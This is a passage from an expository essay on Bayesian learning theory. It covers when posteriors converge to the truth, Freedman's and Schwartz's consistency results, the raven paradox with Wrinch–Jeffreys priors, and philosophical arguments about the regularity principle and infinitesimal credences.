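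A low average loss does not guarantee even weak merging. Leike describes a forecaster that is certain of a one at every step, except at ever rarer steps when it gives a one a probability of only 1/2. Suppose these lapses come at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the data are all ones. The average loss per step goes to zero, but the lapses never stop. A learner that gives "always ones" a prior of 0.001 can lapse like this at most nine times, because each lapse adds 0.69 nats to its total loss, which cannot exceed 6.9 nats.

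### Predicting the data and identifying the truth

None of these results requires the learner to identify the true hypothesis. A learner does so if the posterior of that hypothesis converges to one. That cannot happen if a rival with a positive prior always makes the same forecasts, as with the two coins of different denominations but equal bias.

Sterkenburg and de Heide note that identification also can't be guaranteed if two hypotheses make the same forecasts only from some point on. Suppose a coin is fair, and the learner gives equal priors to "fair throughout" and "rigged to land heads on the first three tosses, and fair afterwards". The fair coin has a one in eight chance of landing heads on all three, in which case the false hypothesis gets a posterior of 8/9. Both hypotheses treat the coin as fair from the fourth toss on, so that posterior never changes, but the learner's forecasts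 match the true probabilities.

Even unlimited data can fail to distinguish two hypotheses that assign different probabilities to every toss. Suppose a coin is fair, but a rival hypothesis puts the chance of heads at 5/6 on the first toss, 3/4 on the second, 7/10 on the third and 1/2 + 1/(n + 2) on the nth. The difference from a fair coin shrinks so fast that the KL divergences over an unlimited number of tosses add up to only about 0.9 nats, enough to shift the odds by a factor of about 2.4. A learner who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the rival would therefore typically remain confident in it.

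The learner can therefore be sure of identifying the truth only if evidence against each rival accumulates without limit. This means that for each rival, some event, possibly about the whole infinite sequence, has probability one under the truth and zero under the rival. For two coins with different constant biases, one such event is that the long-run share of heads equals the true coin's bias. If every rival in a countable space meets this condition, the posterior of the truth converges to one with probability one under the truth. In the number game with random examples, a rival concept meets the condition if it contains a different set of numbers from the true concept, because the program draws every example from the same distribution.

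At the other extreme, a forecaster with the wrong probabilities can make as few mistakes as an informed one. In another of Leike's examples, a coin lands heads a third of the time, but the forecaster thinks it lands heads a quarter of the time. Both this forecaster and someone who knows the true bias guess tails on every toss, so they always make the same number of mistakes. The forecaster never corrects its probability, an error that would show up in its log loss.

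### Doob's theorem

A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1953 seems to offer more than any of this, because it does not require the truth to have a positive prior. In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) state a version for a learner who observes a growing record of data. It applies to any claim whose truth depends only on the complete infinite sequence of data, such as "the share of heads converges to a number above a half". The learner's credence in such a claim converges to one if the claim is true and to zero if it is false, except on a set of sequences that has probability zero.

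The weakness is that this probability is the learner's own. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair is also certain that the share of heads will converge to a half. If the coin has a bias of 0.7, they will remain certain of a falsehood forever. Doob's theorem still holds for them, because they give probability zero to the sequences on which they go wrong.

Open-minded learners have such blind spots as well. Many Bayesian models of coin tossing treat the order of the results as irrelevant, which makes the learner certain that the share of heads will converge to some number. If the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the share of heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, but the learner remains certain that it will converge. Gong and colleagues call a sequence deceptive if it leads the learner to certainty about a falsehood. They point out that this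 certainty feels the same to the learner as certainty about a truth.

Clark Glymour and John Earman both objected to Bayesians' use of such theorems on these grounds. Nielsen (2019) reports in *Essays on Learning and Induction* that Earman complained of the theorems' "narcissistic character", and that Glymour argued they show only that Bayesians are certain they will converge to the truth. Gordon Belot later made a related charge of arrogance.

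The objection no longer applies when the truth has a positive prior. Let F be the set of sequences on which the learner's credence in some claim fails to converge to the right answer. Doob's theorem gives P(F) = 0, and the inequality for weighted averages gives P(F) ≥ w × T(F). Since the truth's prior w is positive, T(F) must also be zero. Failure therefore has probability zero under the true distribution T as well as under the learner's distribution P.

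So a learner who gives a prior of 0.999 to a fair coin and 0.001 to a coin with a bias of 0.7 will succeed with probability one whichever coin it is. If the second prior is zero and the coin has a bias of 0.7, the same argument yields only 0 ≥ 0 × T(F), which allows T(F) to be anything up to one. The argument also guarantees nothing for any particular bias when the learner spreads its prior over a continuum. In infinite-dimensional problems, there are serious counterexamples.

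A result that holds with probability one can still fail. A fair coin could land heads on every toss forever, and a learner who considered a two-headed coin possible would become convinced of the wrong hypothesis. But that sequence has probability zero under the true hypothesis, whatever the learner believes.

### Late convergence and unreasonable beliefs

The theorems do not limit how long the learner's forecasts can take to become good. Suppose all emeralds are green, and a learner gives that hypothesis a prior of 0.001. It gives the other 0.999 to the hypothesis that the first million emeralds anyone examines are green and all later ones are blue. Both hypotheses predict the first million observations perfectly, so the posteriors do not change. The learner then assigns a probability of 0.999 to the next emerald being blue. When it turns out to be green, the learner loses 6.9 nats, the most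 it can lose in total with that prior, and becomes certain that all emeralds are green.

Every theorem above holds for this learner. It only ever makes one mistake, and it identifies the true hypothesis. But for the first million observations it is almost sure of an absurd hypothesis. The switch could come after any number of emeralds, so no fixed number of observations is enough to identify the truth under every regular prior.

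The example adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Neth (2022) uses the same puzzle in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* to make a similar point, that long-run convergence gives no reason to think it more sensible to expect another green emerald after seeing a finite number of green ones. A reason for that expectation has to come from elsewhere, such as an argument that simpler hypotheses deserve higher priors.

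In the number game, KL divergence gave an estimate of the time to recovery because every random example provided new evidence about the concepts. In the emerald case, no observation distinguishes the two hypotheses until the million-and-first emerald. To know how long convergence will take, a learner therefore has to look at when the rival hypotheses' predictions diverge.

The theorems also assume a supply of data, but a learner's actions often determine what it sees. Leike studies this problem in AIXI, an idealised agent that gives a positive prior to every environment a computer program could simulate. Merging ensures that such an agent learns how well its current course of action works, but Leike shows that a badly chosen prior can still make it behave disastrously. If the agent starts out nearly certain that any departure from its current course would be catastrophic, it may never try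 one and so never get the observations that would correct the mistake.

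## What replaces a positive prior when hypotheses form a continuum?

A coin's bias can be any number from 0 to 1, and no prior can give all of those numbers a positive real probability. Because the total cannot exceed one, at most ten biases can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. Every positive probability is above one of these thresholds, so all the biases that have one can be put in a list, starting with those at 1/10 or above. But Georg Cantor proved that no list contains every number between 0 and 1. Any prior therefore gives probability zero to all but a countable set of biases, unless the learner uses infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number.

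The guarantees that hold when the true hypothesis has a positive prior therefore do not cover most coins. People still estimate biases successfully with a prior density, which gives positive probability to ranges of biases but zero probability to any single bias.

### Support

A learner with a uniform prior can learn that a coin has a bias of 0.7 even though it gives that exact value a probability of zero. The range from 0.65 to 0.75 has a prior probability of 0.1. If 70 of the first 100 tosses land heads, the range's posterior probability is about 0.73. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, it is above 0.999. As the tosses accumulate, the posterior concentrates in smaller and smaller intervals around 0.7.

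This works because biases very close to 0.7 predict the tosses almost as well as 0.7 does, and together they have a positive prior. A hypothesis is in the support of a prior if every neighbourhood of it has positive prior probability. For a coin, the neighbourhoods of a bias are the open intervals around it. If the prior covers only biases below a half, 0.7 is outside the support, and the learner is misspecified.

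A hypothesis can be in the support even if the learner is certain that it is false. Suppose a prior on a coin's bias gives positive probability to every rational number between 0 and 1 and zero to every other number. This is possible because the rational numbers can be listed in a sequence. If the true bias is 1/√2, which is irrational, the learner has ruled it out. But every interval around 1/√2 contains rational numbers, so the posterior concentrates on rational numbers closer and closer to the true bias as the tosses accumulate.

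The learner has a weaker guarantee when it can rely only on hypotheses near the truth. With a positive prior w on the truth, its total excess log loss could never exceed ln(1/w). With a continuum, Hutter's limit grows with the number of observations n, roughly as (d/2) ln n, where d is the number of unknown parameters. For the coin with a bias of 0.7 and a uniform prior, the limit on the expected excess loss is about 3.3 nats after a thousand tosses and 6.8 after a million. The average excess loss per toss still goes to zero.

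### Are all ravens black?

A learner who only wants to estimate a proportion can do without a positive prior on any exact value. A learner who wants to know whether an exact law is true cannot. Hutter illustrates this with ravens. Let θ be the proportion of black ravens in an unlimited population, with a uniform prior, and suppose that the first n ravens are all black. The posterior probability that at least 99% of ravens are black is then

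P(θ ≥ 0.99 | n black ravens) = 1 − 0.99^(n+1).

This comes to 0.64 after 100 ravens, 0.993 after 500 and 0.99996 after 1,000. But the hypothesis that all ravens are black (θ = 1) starts with a probability of zero and stays there.

The problem remains if the law is stated about the ravens themselves instead of θ, which is unobservable. Under the uniform prior, the probability that the next k ravens are all black is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which goes to zero as k grows. After 1,000 black ravens, the learner gives the next 1,001 only an even chance of all being black, and the next million a chance of about 1 in 1,000.

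The problem also arises in finite populations. Wagenmakers and Matzke (2024), in *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up*, recount a result the philosopher C. D. Broad published in 1918. If there are N ravens and the first n seen are black, the probability that all N are black is (n + 1)/(N + 1), or roughly the share of ravens already seen. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys complained that someone who had seen one in a thousand of England's feathered animals, all with beaks, would have to give "all animals with feathers have beaks" a probability of about 1/1,000, though nobody reasons that way.

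Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch proposed a remedy in the early 1920s, which was to give the law a prior probability of its own. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015), they were the first to note that induction is impossible otherwise. Suppose the learner puts half the prior on θ = 1 and spreads the other half uniformly. The law gives n black ravens in a row a probability of 1. The uniform half gives them a probability of 1/(n + 1), because it makes every possible number of black ravens, from 0 to n, equally likely. By Bayes's rule, the posterior of the law is

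(1/2) / [1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

The posterior probability that all ravens are black is 0.93 after 12 black ravens and 0.99999 after 100,000. A single white raven reduces it to zero, and the learner then continues as if the prior had been uniform from the start.

Wagenmakers and Matzke credit the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane with first doing this kind of calculation, in 1932. Haldane also worked out what it implies for the next observation. After n black ravens, the chance that the next one is not black is 1/(n + 2) under the uniform prior, but 1/(n + 2)² when the law has half the prior probability. After 12 black ravens, those chances are 1 in 14 and 1 in 196.

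The size of the prior matters more for the law than it did for a concept in the number game. Each black raven raises the odds of the law by a smaller factor than the one before, and after n of them the odds have risen by a factor of only n + 1. If the law starts at one in a thousand, it takes about a thousand black ravens to make it as probable as not, and if it starts at one in a million, it takes about a million. In the number game, the same thousandfold cut in the prior required just over three more examples. The difference arises because the uniform half of the prior includes proportions such as 0.9999, which predict black ravens almost as well as the law does.

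### Carnap and Popper

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's logic of induction also gives universal laws zero probability in an infinite universe, however much evidence supports them. After n black ravens in a row, his rules give the next raven a probability of the form (n + a)/(n + a + b) of being black, where a and b are positive constants. Setting both to 1 gives Laplace's rule. The probability that all future ravens are black is the product of the predictions for the next raven, the one after that and so on without end. These factors approach one so slowly that the product is zero for every positive b. Carnap accepted this and argued that people in practice rely on the weaker claim that the next instance will conform to the law.

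Karl Popper drew the more radical conclusion in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that if universal laws always have probability zero, scientists cannot value well-tested laws for their probability. He held that a good theory is highly informative and survives severe tests, and that this "corroboration" differs from probability.

Popper's conclusion depends on the learner having to give the law a prior of zero. The Wrinch–Jeffreys prior shows that this isn't necessary, because it obeys all the rules of probability and still lets evidence support the law. Popper's argument for a zero prior rests partly on treating separate instances as independent. If each raven independently has a 0.9 chance of being black, the chance that all of infinitely many ravens are black is zero. But independence also means that the thousandth raven still has a 0.9 chance of being black after 999 black ones, so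 the assumption rules out learning about unobserved ravens from observed ones.

A more general result also counts against the claim that the prior must be zero. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) assign probabilities to all the sentences of a rich logical language. They prove that some assignments are consistent, allow observations to confirm universal sentences, and make the probability of a universal sentence the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n instances all hold. The proof does not determine how much prior probability a given law should get. Hutter notes that the same reasoning would give separate priors to other special values of θ, such as 1/2 for a fair coin and 1/6 for a fair die.

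### Freedman's theorems

The coin example suggests that a learner who only wants to get close to the truth can replace a positive prior on the truth with a prior whose support contains it. In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), the statistician David Freedman worked out when that is enough. Doob's theorem already guaranteed success except on a set of hypotheses to which the learner gives probability zero. Freedman pointed out that this is satisfactory if the true hypothesis is a random draw from the learner's prior. But if the truth is fixed and unknown, and the prior is only a convenient choice, the learner needs to know which hypotheses the theorem leaves out.

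Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, explains Freedman's answers for philosophers. A prior is consistent at a hypothesis if, when that hypothesis generates the data, the posterior concentrates around it with probability one. Freedman showed that for repeated independent observations of the same kind with finitely many possible outcomes, such as throws of a die, a prior is consistent at exactly the hypotheses in its support. Diaconis and Freedman (1990), in *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities*, later proved a stronger result for a die with k sides. If the prior gives enough probability to all reasonable regions, the posterior concentrates near the observed frequencies on every sequence of throws.

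With infinitely many possible outcomes, the truth must still be in the prior's support, but this no longer guarantees that the learner will converge to it. Freedman constructed a prior for an unknown distribution over the positive integers. The true distribution was geometric with parameter 1/4, like the number of tosses needed to get the first head from a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. Every neighbourhood of the truth had positive prior probability, yet the posterior converged, with probability one, to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. Belot adds that Freedman's method can produce, for any truth and any falsehood, a prior that has the truth in its support but leads the learner to the falsehood.

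A simpler construction shows how this can happen. The true coin is the same, but each observation is the number of tosses up to the first head. The learner gives half the prior to the false hypothesis that the coin lands heads three-quarters of the time. It splits the other half among truncated versions of the truth, which match it except that the count never exceeds some limit k. For large k, the truncated version gives every event nearly its true probability, so every neighbourhood of the truth has a positive prior. But the prior on each version is proportional to e^(−2^k), which shrinks extremely fast as k grows.

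After 100 observations, the largest count is typically about 17, which refutes every version with a limit below 17. The remaining versions had a combined prior of only about e^(−131,000). The false hypothesis predicts badly, losing 2.2 nats per observation to the truth, but over 100 observations that is a factor of only e^220. It is therefore far more probable than the remaining versions, and its lead grows as the data accumulate. The hypotheses that resemble the truth are all refuted one after another, and those not yet refuted are always too improbable to overtake the false one.

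Freedman showed in 1965 that such failures are typical in one mathematical sense. Among all pairs of a prior and a true distribution over the positive integers, those in which the prior is consistent at the truth form a meagre set, meaning a countable union of sets that each leave gaps everywhere. In Belot's version of the result, a typical prior has every hypothesis in its support but is consistent only at a meagre set of them. For an ordinary coin or die, however, a typical prior is consistent everywhere.

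"Typical" here does not mean "probable". Belot himself points out that a meagre set of numbers between 0 and 1 can have a total length of one, so a number drawn at random will fall in it with probability one. The 1965 theorem does show that keeping every hypothesis in the support leaves a great deal of room for failure when there are infinitely many outcomes.

### Priors that statisticians actually use

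Freedman designed the 1963 prior to fail, and Bayesians replied that nobody would use it. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, answered with a prior that practising Bayesians had recommended. They considered a common problem in which a learner estimates an unknown quantity from many readings, each off by a random error. The learner knows only that positive and negative errors of the same size are equally likely. The learner gives the quantity a normal prior and needs a second prior for the unknown distribution of the errors.

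For that second prior, Diaconis and Freedman used a symmetric version of the Dirichlet prior, a standard choice for unknown distributions, centred on the Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails). They then found a smooth, symmetric distribution of errors, with its highest peak at zero and a lower peak on each side, for which the estimate never converges. With many readings, the estimate is about equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. Both the average and the median of the readings would have converged to the right answer.

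For this error distribution, the estimate is much the same as if the learner were certain that the errors follow the Cauchy curve. Suppose for simplicity that every error is either +2 or −2. The Cauchy curve that fits such readings best is centred about 1.73 above or below the true value, close to one cluster of readings, with the other cluster as outliers. Small chance differences between the clusters determine whether the best fit lies above or below the true value. Diaconis and Freedman argue that the estimate does converge if the error distribution has a single peak and falls away steadily on both sides.

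Some critics objected that the troublesome error distribution was outside the support, because a Dirichlet prior produces only discrete distributions, which put all their probability on separate points. Diaconis and Freedman replied that the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that distribution, so the distribution is in the support by definition. They concluded that in problems with very many unknowns "the prior can swamp the data", however much data there is.

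The Wrinch–Jeffreys remedy can also cause this kind of trouble. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, showed that a consistent prior for an unknown distribution over the integers can become inconsistent when one particular distribution gets a positive probability of its own. This doesn't happen in the raven example, which has only two outcomes, black or not black. There, the extra probability on θ = 1 removes nothing from the support, and Freedman's first theorem still applies.

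### Why closeness in KL divergence matters

Support depends on what counts as a neighbourhood. In the examples so far, two distributions were close if they gave nearly the same probabilities to events. But the posterior depends on likelihoods, and one distribution can give the data a far lower likelihood than another even when both assign nearly the same probability to every event.

Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, gives an example with one unknown number. The true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. Under each rival, labelled by a number θ up to a half, readings below θ almost never occur, readings between θ and 2θ are less common than under the truth, and the rest are slightly more common to compensate. When θ is 0.01, the rival and the truth differ by at most about 0.015 in the probability they give to any event. But the rival's density below 0.01 is only about 10^−43, so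 each reading there lowers its log-likelihood by 99 nats relative to the truth. On average one reading in a hundred falls there, so the rival's KL divergence from the truth is about 0.99 nats per reading. A rival with θ = 0.4 differs much more from the truth in the probabilities it gives to events, but its KL divergence is only about 0.54 nats, so the data favour it over the rival with θ = 0.01.

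Whether the learner succeeds then depends on how much prior probability lies near θ = 0. After n readings, there will usually be no evidence yet against the rivals with θ well below 1/n. Under a uniform prior, their share of the prior shrinks roughly as 1/n, while the likelihood of the distant rivals shrinks exponentially, so the learner finds the truth. If the prior is so thin near zero that the rivals below 1/n have a share of only about e^(−n²), the distant rivals end up with most of the posterior probability, even though the truth is in the support of both priors.

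Schwartz's theorem gives two conditions that together rule out such failures when the observations are independent. The first is that every KL neighbourhood of the truth t has a positive prior, meaning that for every ε > 0, the hypotheses h with KL(t, h) < ε have a positive total prior. The second is that for any neighbourhood V within which the learner wants to locate the truth, some statistical test can distinguish the truth from every hypothesis outside V, with error probabilities that go to zero at a common rate for all those hypotheses. If both conditions hold, the posterior probability of everything outside V goes to zero with probability one.

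The proof compares how fast two likelihoods fall relative to that of the truth. If a test works on one batch of data, repeating it on further batches makes its error probability shrink exponentially. It follows that the average likelihood of the hypotheses outside V eventually falls below e^(−rn) times the likelihood of the truth, for some positive r. Meanwhile, a hypothesis within ε of the truth in KL divergence loses less than ε nats per observation on average, so the average likelihood of these close hypotheses falls no faster than about e^(−εn). If their total prior is w, the odds of "outside V" against the close hypotheses are at most roughly

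e^(−(r − ε)n) / w.

The first condition holds for every ε, so the learner can choose ε smaller than r, and these odds then go to zero however small w is. If r is 0.1, ε is 0.05 and w is one in a billion, the upper bound on the odds falls below one after about 415 observations. The arithmetic is the same as in the number game, except that the total prior of a small KL neighbourhood replaces the prior of the true concept.

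Schwartz's first condition fails in the earlier counterexamples. In the coin-tossing construction, each truncated version gives probability zero to counts that do occur, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite, and the only other hypothesis is 2.2 nats away. Tests are easy to find there, because comparing probabilities with observed frequencies can detect a distribution that gives the wrong probabilities to the first few counts. In the noisy-readings problem, the Dirichlet prior produces only discrete distributions, and every one of them is infinitely far in KL divergence from a smooth distribution of errors. In a published comment on Diaconis and Freedman, the statistician Andrew Barron called the Dirichlet a poor choice because the overall likelihood it gives the data is exponentially smaller than that of any fixed distribution.

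The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In Schwartz's example, the uniform prior succeeds even though it gives zero probability to a small KL neighbourhood of the truth. A learner who cannot verify the conditions may still converge on the truth, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

### Priors known to be consistent

Freedman's 1963 paper also gave a way to build consistent priors for distributions over the positive integers, which Diaconis and Freedman explain with a stick of length one. The first piece broken off is a random fraction of the stick, and its length is the probability of the outcome 1. The second piece is a random fraction of what remains, and its length is the probability of the outcome 2, and so on without end. If the fractions are independent and each is uniform between 0 and 1, the resulting prior is consistent at every distribution over the positive integers.

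This prior succeeds because it splits one infinite problem into many finite ones. The third fraction, for example, is the probability of getting a 3 given that the outcome is 3 or more. Learning it from only the observations that are 3 or more is the same as learning a coin's bias, and a uniform prior on a coin's bias is consistent. Learning one fraction doesn't affect the others, so prior assumptions about rare outcomes can't distort the estimates for common ones.

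Priors built in this way are called tail-free, and the fractions need not be uniform. Dirichlet priors over the integers are tail-free. Fabius (1964), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates*, extended most of Freedman's results to distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1. The Dirichlet prior is therefore consistent when the learner is estimating the distribution of the data itself. It failed in the noisy-readings problem because the learner also had to find the centre of the distribution.

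For smooth densities, statisticians usually start from Schwartz's first condition and add a requirement that depends on how precisely they want to recover the density. De Blasi and Walker (2012), in *Bayesian asymptotics with misspecified models*, describe one such requirement. One covers the hypothesis space with small balls of equal size, raises each ball's prior probability to some fixed power between 0 and 1, and adds up the results. If the total is finite for every ball size, the posterior concentrates on densities close to the truth overall. The total is infinite if the prior spreads too much probability over too many very different densities, some of which could fit the data by luck. De Blasi and Walker work out what this requires of several kinds of prior, including priors on mixtures of bell curves and priors on polynomials of unknown degree, where high degrees must have very low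 probability.

A learner usually cannot tell a good prior from a bad one by checking that it looks reasonable. Freedman's stick-breaking method lets the learner choose almost any prior for the probabilities of, say, the first thousand outcomes and leave the rest to random breaks, so a consistent prior can come as close as one likes to any given prior, including an inconsistent one. Diaconis and Freedman therefore recommend testing a prior on imaginary data before using it. If someone had tested the recommended prior on their three-peaked errors, the estimate would have swung from one side of the true value to the other, a good reason to change the prior.

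## Does rationality require a nonzero credence in every possibility?

A learner with a uniform prior on a coin's bias gives every exact bias a credence of zero, yet learns the bias as precisely as the data allow. According to the regularity principle, a rational person gives nonzero credence to everything possible, so that learner is still irrational. How much the principle demands depends on what "possible" means.

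Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* distinguishes several senses of "possibility". Abner Shimony, John Kemeny and Rudolf Carnap meant logical possibility, so that only contradictions get a credence of zero. If logic is understood narrowly, this requirement is too strong. "Clinton is the number 17" is not a logical contradiction, as Hájek points out in *Staying Regular?*, but anyone can safely give it a credence of zero. David Lewis seems to have meant metaphysical possibility, or truth in at least one way the world could have been. The world could have contained no thinking beings, but nobody who considers that hypothesis needs to give it any credence. Requiring a nonzero credence only in metaphysical possibilities can also be too weak. Many philosophers hold that water could not have been anything but H2O, in which case the principle would let someone be certain of this before doing any chemistry.

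Hájek considers doxastic possibility the most promising sense of possibility. A proposition is doxastically possible for someone if that person is not certain that it is false. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, uses this sense too, so the principle allows zero credence only in propositions that a person is certain are false. This version permits dogmatism, since someone who is certain that Jupiter has no moons can give zero credence to its having moons and still obey the principle. Criticising that person requires a further principle about what people may be certain of. Easwaran and Hájek reject even this modest version, so they have to answer the arguments for it.

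### Learning something that had credence zero

Lewis argued in 1980 that people must be able to learn anything that is possible for them. The credence in A given B is usually defined as P(A and B) / P(B), which has no value if P(B) is zero, so a person could not conditionalise on B. Learning something should not leave a rational person with no credences, so they must give a nonzero credence to anything they might learn.

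Easwaran and Hájek reject the definition. Suppose a dart lands at a random point on a line from 0 to 1. Given that it lands exactly on 1/2, the probability that it lands on 1/2 is obviously one, but the ratio is 0/0. They propose to treat conditional probability as primitive, meaning that it is a basic notion instead of a ratio of other probabilities. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi had already developed theories of this kind. Conditional probabilities still have to obey the multiplication rule

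P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B).

If P(B) is zero, both sides are zero whatever the value of P(A | B), so the rule allows P(A | B) to be one, which is the obvious answer. A person can then conditionalise on the dart's exact landing point.

A second argument concerns the hypothesis rather than the evidence. Lewis and Brian Skyrms both observed that someone who gives A zero credence and updates by conditionalisation will never believe A, whatever the evidence. For any possibility, some evidence could persuade a reasonable person of it, so a reasonable person gives every possibility a nonzero credence.

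With primitive conditional probability, a credence of zero can later increase. Easwaran describes one way this can happen, where a person has an ordered series of probability functions. The first function gives the person's current credences and the others are in reserve. When the person learns something, they discard every function that gave it probability zero and conditionalise the rest.

The observer who was sure that the stranger with three coins had picked a fair one could have a first function that gives the two-headed coin a probability of zero and a reserve function that gives it a probability of one. If the observer turns the coin over and sees heads on both sides, the observer switches to the reserve function, and the credence in the two-headed coin jumps from zero to one. If the observer instead sees a thousand heads in a row, the credence stays at zero, because the first function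 gave that run a tiny but positive probability and so remains in use.

In general, a proposition with zero credence can gain credence only from evidence that also had zero credence. Easwaran presents defenders of regularity with a dilemma. If people can learn such evidence, a zero credence isn't permanent. If they can't, because nobody can measure a dart's position with infinite precision, it isn't stubborn to withhold belief in propositions of that kind.

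The second half of the dilemma is more convincing for points on a line than for scientific laws. Nobody can observe that all ravens are black, but many people think a long run of black ravens should make the law more credible. A learner who still gives it zero credence after seeing a million black ravens seems stubborn. Easwaran's reply shows that the argument fails to rule out every zero credence. However, the reply gives no reason to assign zero to a hypothesis that ordinary evidence could support, such as a scientific law or the hypothesis that a coin has two heads.

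### Bets that can lose but never win

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. People whose credences break the probability axioms are open to Dutch books, and many Bayesians take this as a reason to obey the axioms. In 1955 Shimony and Kemeny proposed a stronger condition, which Carnap called strict coherence. It requires that a person's credences not lead to bets that could lose money but could not make any.

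Suppose somebody gives rain zero credence but has not ruled it out. Their fair price for a bet that pays £1 if it rains is £0, so they should be willing to sell the bet for nothing. If it rains they lose £1, and if it stays dry they gain nothing. Refusing to sell is therefore never worse, and it is better if it rains.

*The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* extends the argument to people who never explicitly assign a zero. Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.5 to "it will rain tomorrow" and also to "it will rain and be hot tomorrow". Together, these imply a credence of zero in "it will rain and not be hot", even if the person never states one. They would sell a £10 bet on rain for £5 and buy a £10 bet on hot rain for £5. In dry weather or hot rain the bets cancel out, but in cold rain the person loses £10. A theorem shows that bets like these, which can lose money but never make any,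 exist for any set of credences that doesn't fit a regular probability function, meaning one that gives every possibility a nonzero probability.

Easwaran replies that a person need not accept a bet at exactly its fair price. The arguments need only assume that people accept bets at prices strictly better than that. The original Dutch book argument still works under this assumption. If a set of bets guarantees a loss of £1, one can shift every price slightly in the victim's favour and still guarantee a loss. But the argument for strict coherence fails, because the seller of the bet on rain would now get more than £0 for it and so could gain. At exactly £0, the expected gain is zero whether or not the person sells, and they can break the tie by declining, since only selling could lose them money.

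Hájek thinks decision theory needs revision because of such ties. Suppose one option pays a million dollars if the dart lands exactly on 1/2, and another pays nothing. If you give zero credence to the dart landing there, both options have an expected value of zero, but the first is plainly better. On this view, a decision theory should take into account which outcomes are possible as well as the options' expected values.

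Regularity also creates a problem for decision theory. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, summarises Hájek's objection that if a person must give some positive probability to every coherent hypothesis on which they face a gamble with an infinite expected payoff, every option will have an infinite or undefined expected value. The person then can't decide what to do by comparing expected values.

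### Ranking the possible above the impossible

Easwaran suspects that most defenders of regularity have a simpler reason for it. A possible event is more likely than a contradiction. If one thing is more likely than another, it should have a higher credence. A contradiction has a credence of zero, so a possible event must have a credence above zero.

Easwaran accepts that a possible event is more likely than a contradiction, but denies that their unconditional credences must differ. One alternative is to say that A is more likely than B if A has the higher credence or if it covers every possibility that B covers and at least one more. A contradiction covers no possibilities, so any possible event is more likely than it. Another alternative is to suppose that at least one of A and B is true and compare their conditional credences. If A is possible and B is a contradiction, these are one and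 zero.

In *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, Thong (2023) gives a case in which both of Easwaran's alternatives fail. A fair lottery picks a number between 0 and 1. A person should be equally confident that the winner lies between 0.1 and 0.2 and that it lies between 0.8 and 0.9, endpoints included. If 0.2 is removed from the first range, someone who ranks every possible event above the impossible should be less confident in that range than in the second, because it has lost a possible winner. But both ranges still have a credence of 0.1, neither contains the other, and each has a conditional credence of 0.5 given that the winner lies in one of them. Neither alternative therefore ranks the second range above the first.

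Easwaran could respond by treating the two tests as sufficient but not necessary. Passing one would show that an event is more likely, but failing both would show nothing. Possible events would still beat contradictions, and some comparisons would have no basis in the person's numerical credences. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, goes beyond particular tests and shows that four general claims cannot all be true:

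1. Rational credences are real numbers.
2. Whether a rational person is more confident in one event than in another depends entirely on which events contain which and on the person's credences, conditional or unconditional.
3. If a rational person has a higher conditional credence in A than in B, given that at least one of them happens, they are more confident in A.
4. There are two particular ways to rank the events in a lottery over the natural numbers, and a rational person could hold either.

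Various philosophers have defended versions of the first three claims, and Thong considers the fourth at least plausible. The result challenges the view that real-valued credences and primitive conditional probabilities can together express every difference in confidence. It does not by itself establish regularity, because one can instead reject the second claim and accept that confidence involves more than these numbers and sets. DiBella's *Fair infinite lotteries, qualitative probability, and regularity* (2022) defends a weak comparative version of regularity, which concerns how people rank events and does not require numbers.

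### Infinitesimal credences

Those who reject the first claim can give unlikely possibilities infinitesimal credences. In the 1960s the mathematician Abraham Robinson showed that number systems containing infinitesimals exist. The proof starts with every true statement about the real numbers in a certain formal language. It adds a statement that a new number c is greater than zero and, for each positive real number, a statement that c is smaller than that number. Any finite collection of these statements is true if c is a small enough ordinary number. A standard theorem of logic then implies that all the statements are true together in some number system. The numbers in this system are called hyperreals, and they follow the usual rules of arithmetic, so c has a half, a double and a square.

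Lewis and Skyrms both appealed to hyperreals to preserve regularity. Each point on the dartboard could have the same infinitesimal probability, and so could each ticket in a fair lottery over all the natural numbers. This means giving up countable additivity, the standard axiom that lets one add up the probabilities of an infinite list of exclusive events. An infinite list of infinitesimals does not in general have a sum, so defenders usually require only that probabilities add up for finitely many events.

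Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals don't help in every case. Suppose a fair coin is tossed once a second forever, and let x be the probability that it always lands heads. The first toss has a 1/2 probability of landing heads, so x is half the probability that every later toss lands heads. But the later tosses are also an endless series of fair coin tosses, starting one second later, so they should have the same probability x of all landing heads. Then x = x/2, and the only solution, among hyperreals as well as real numbers, is zero.

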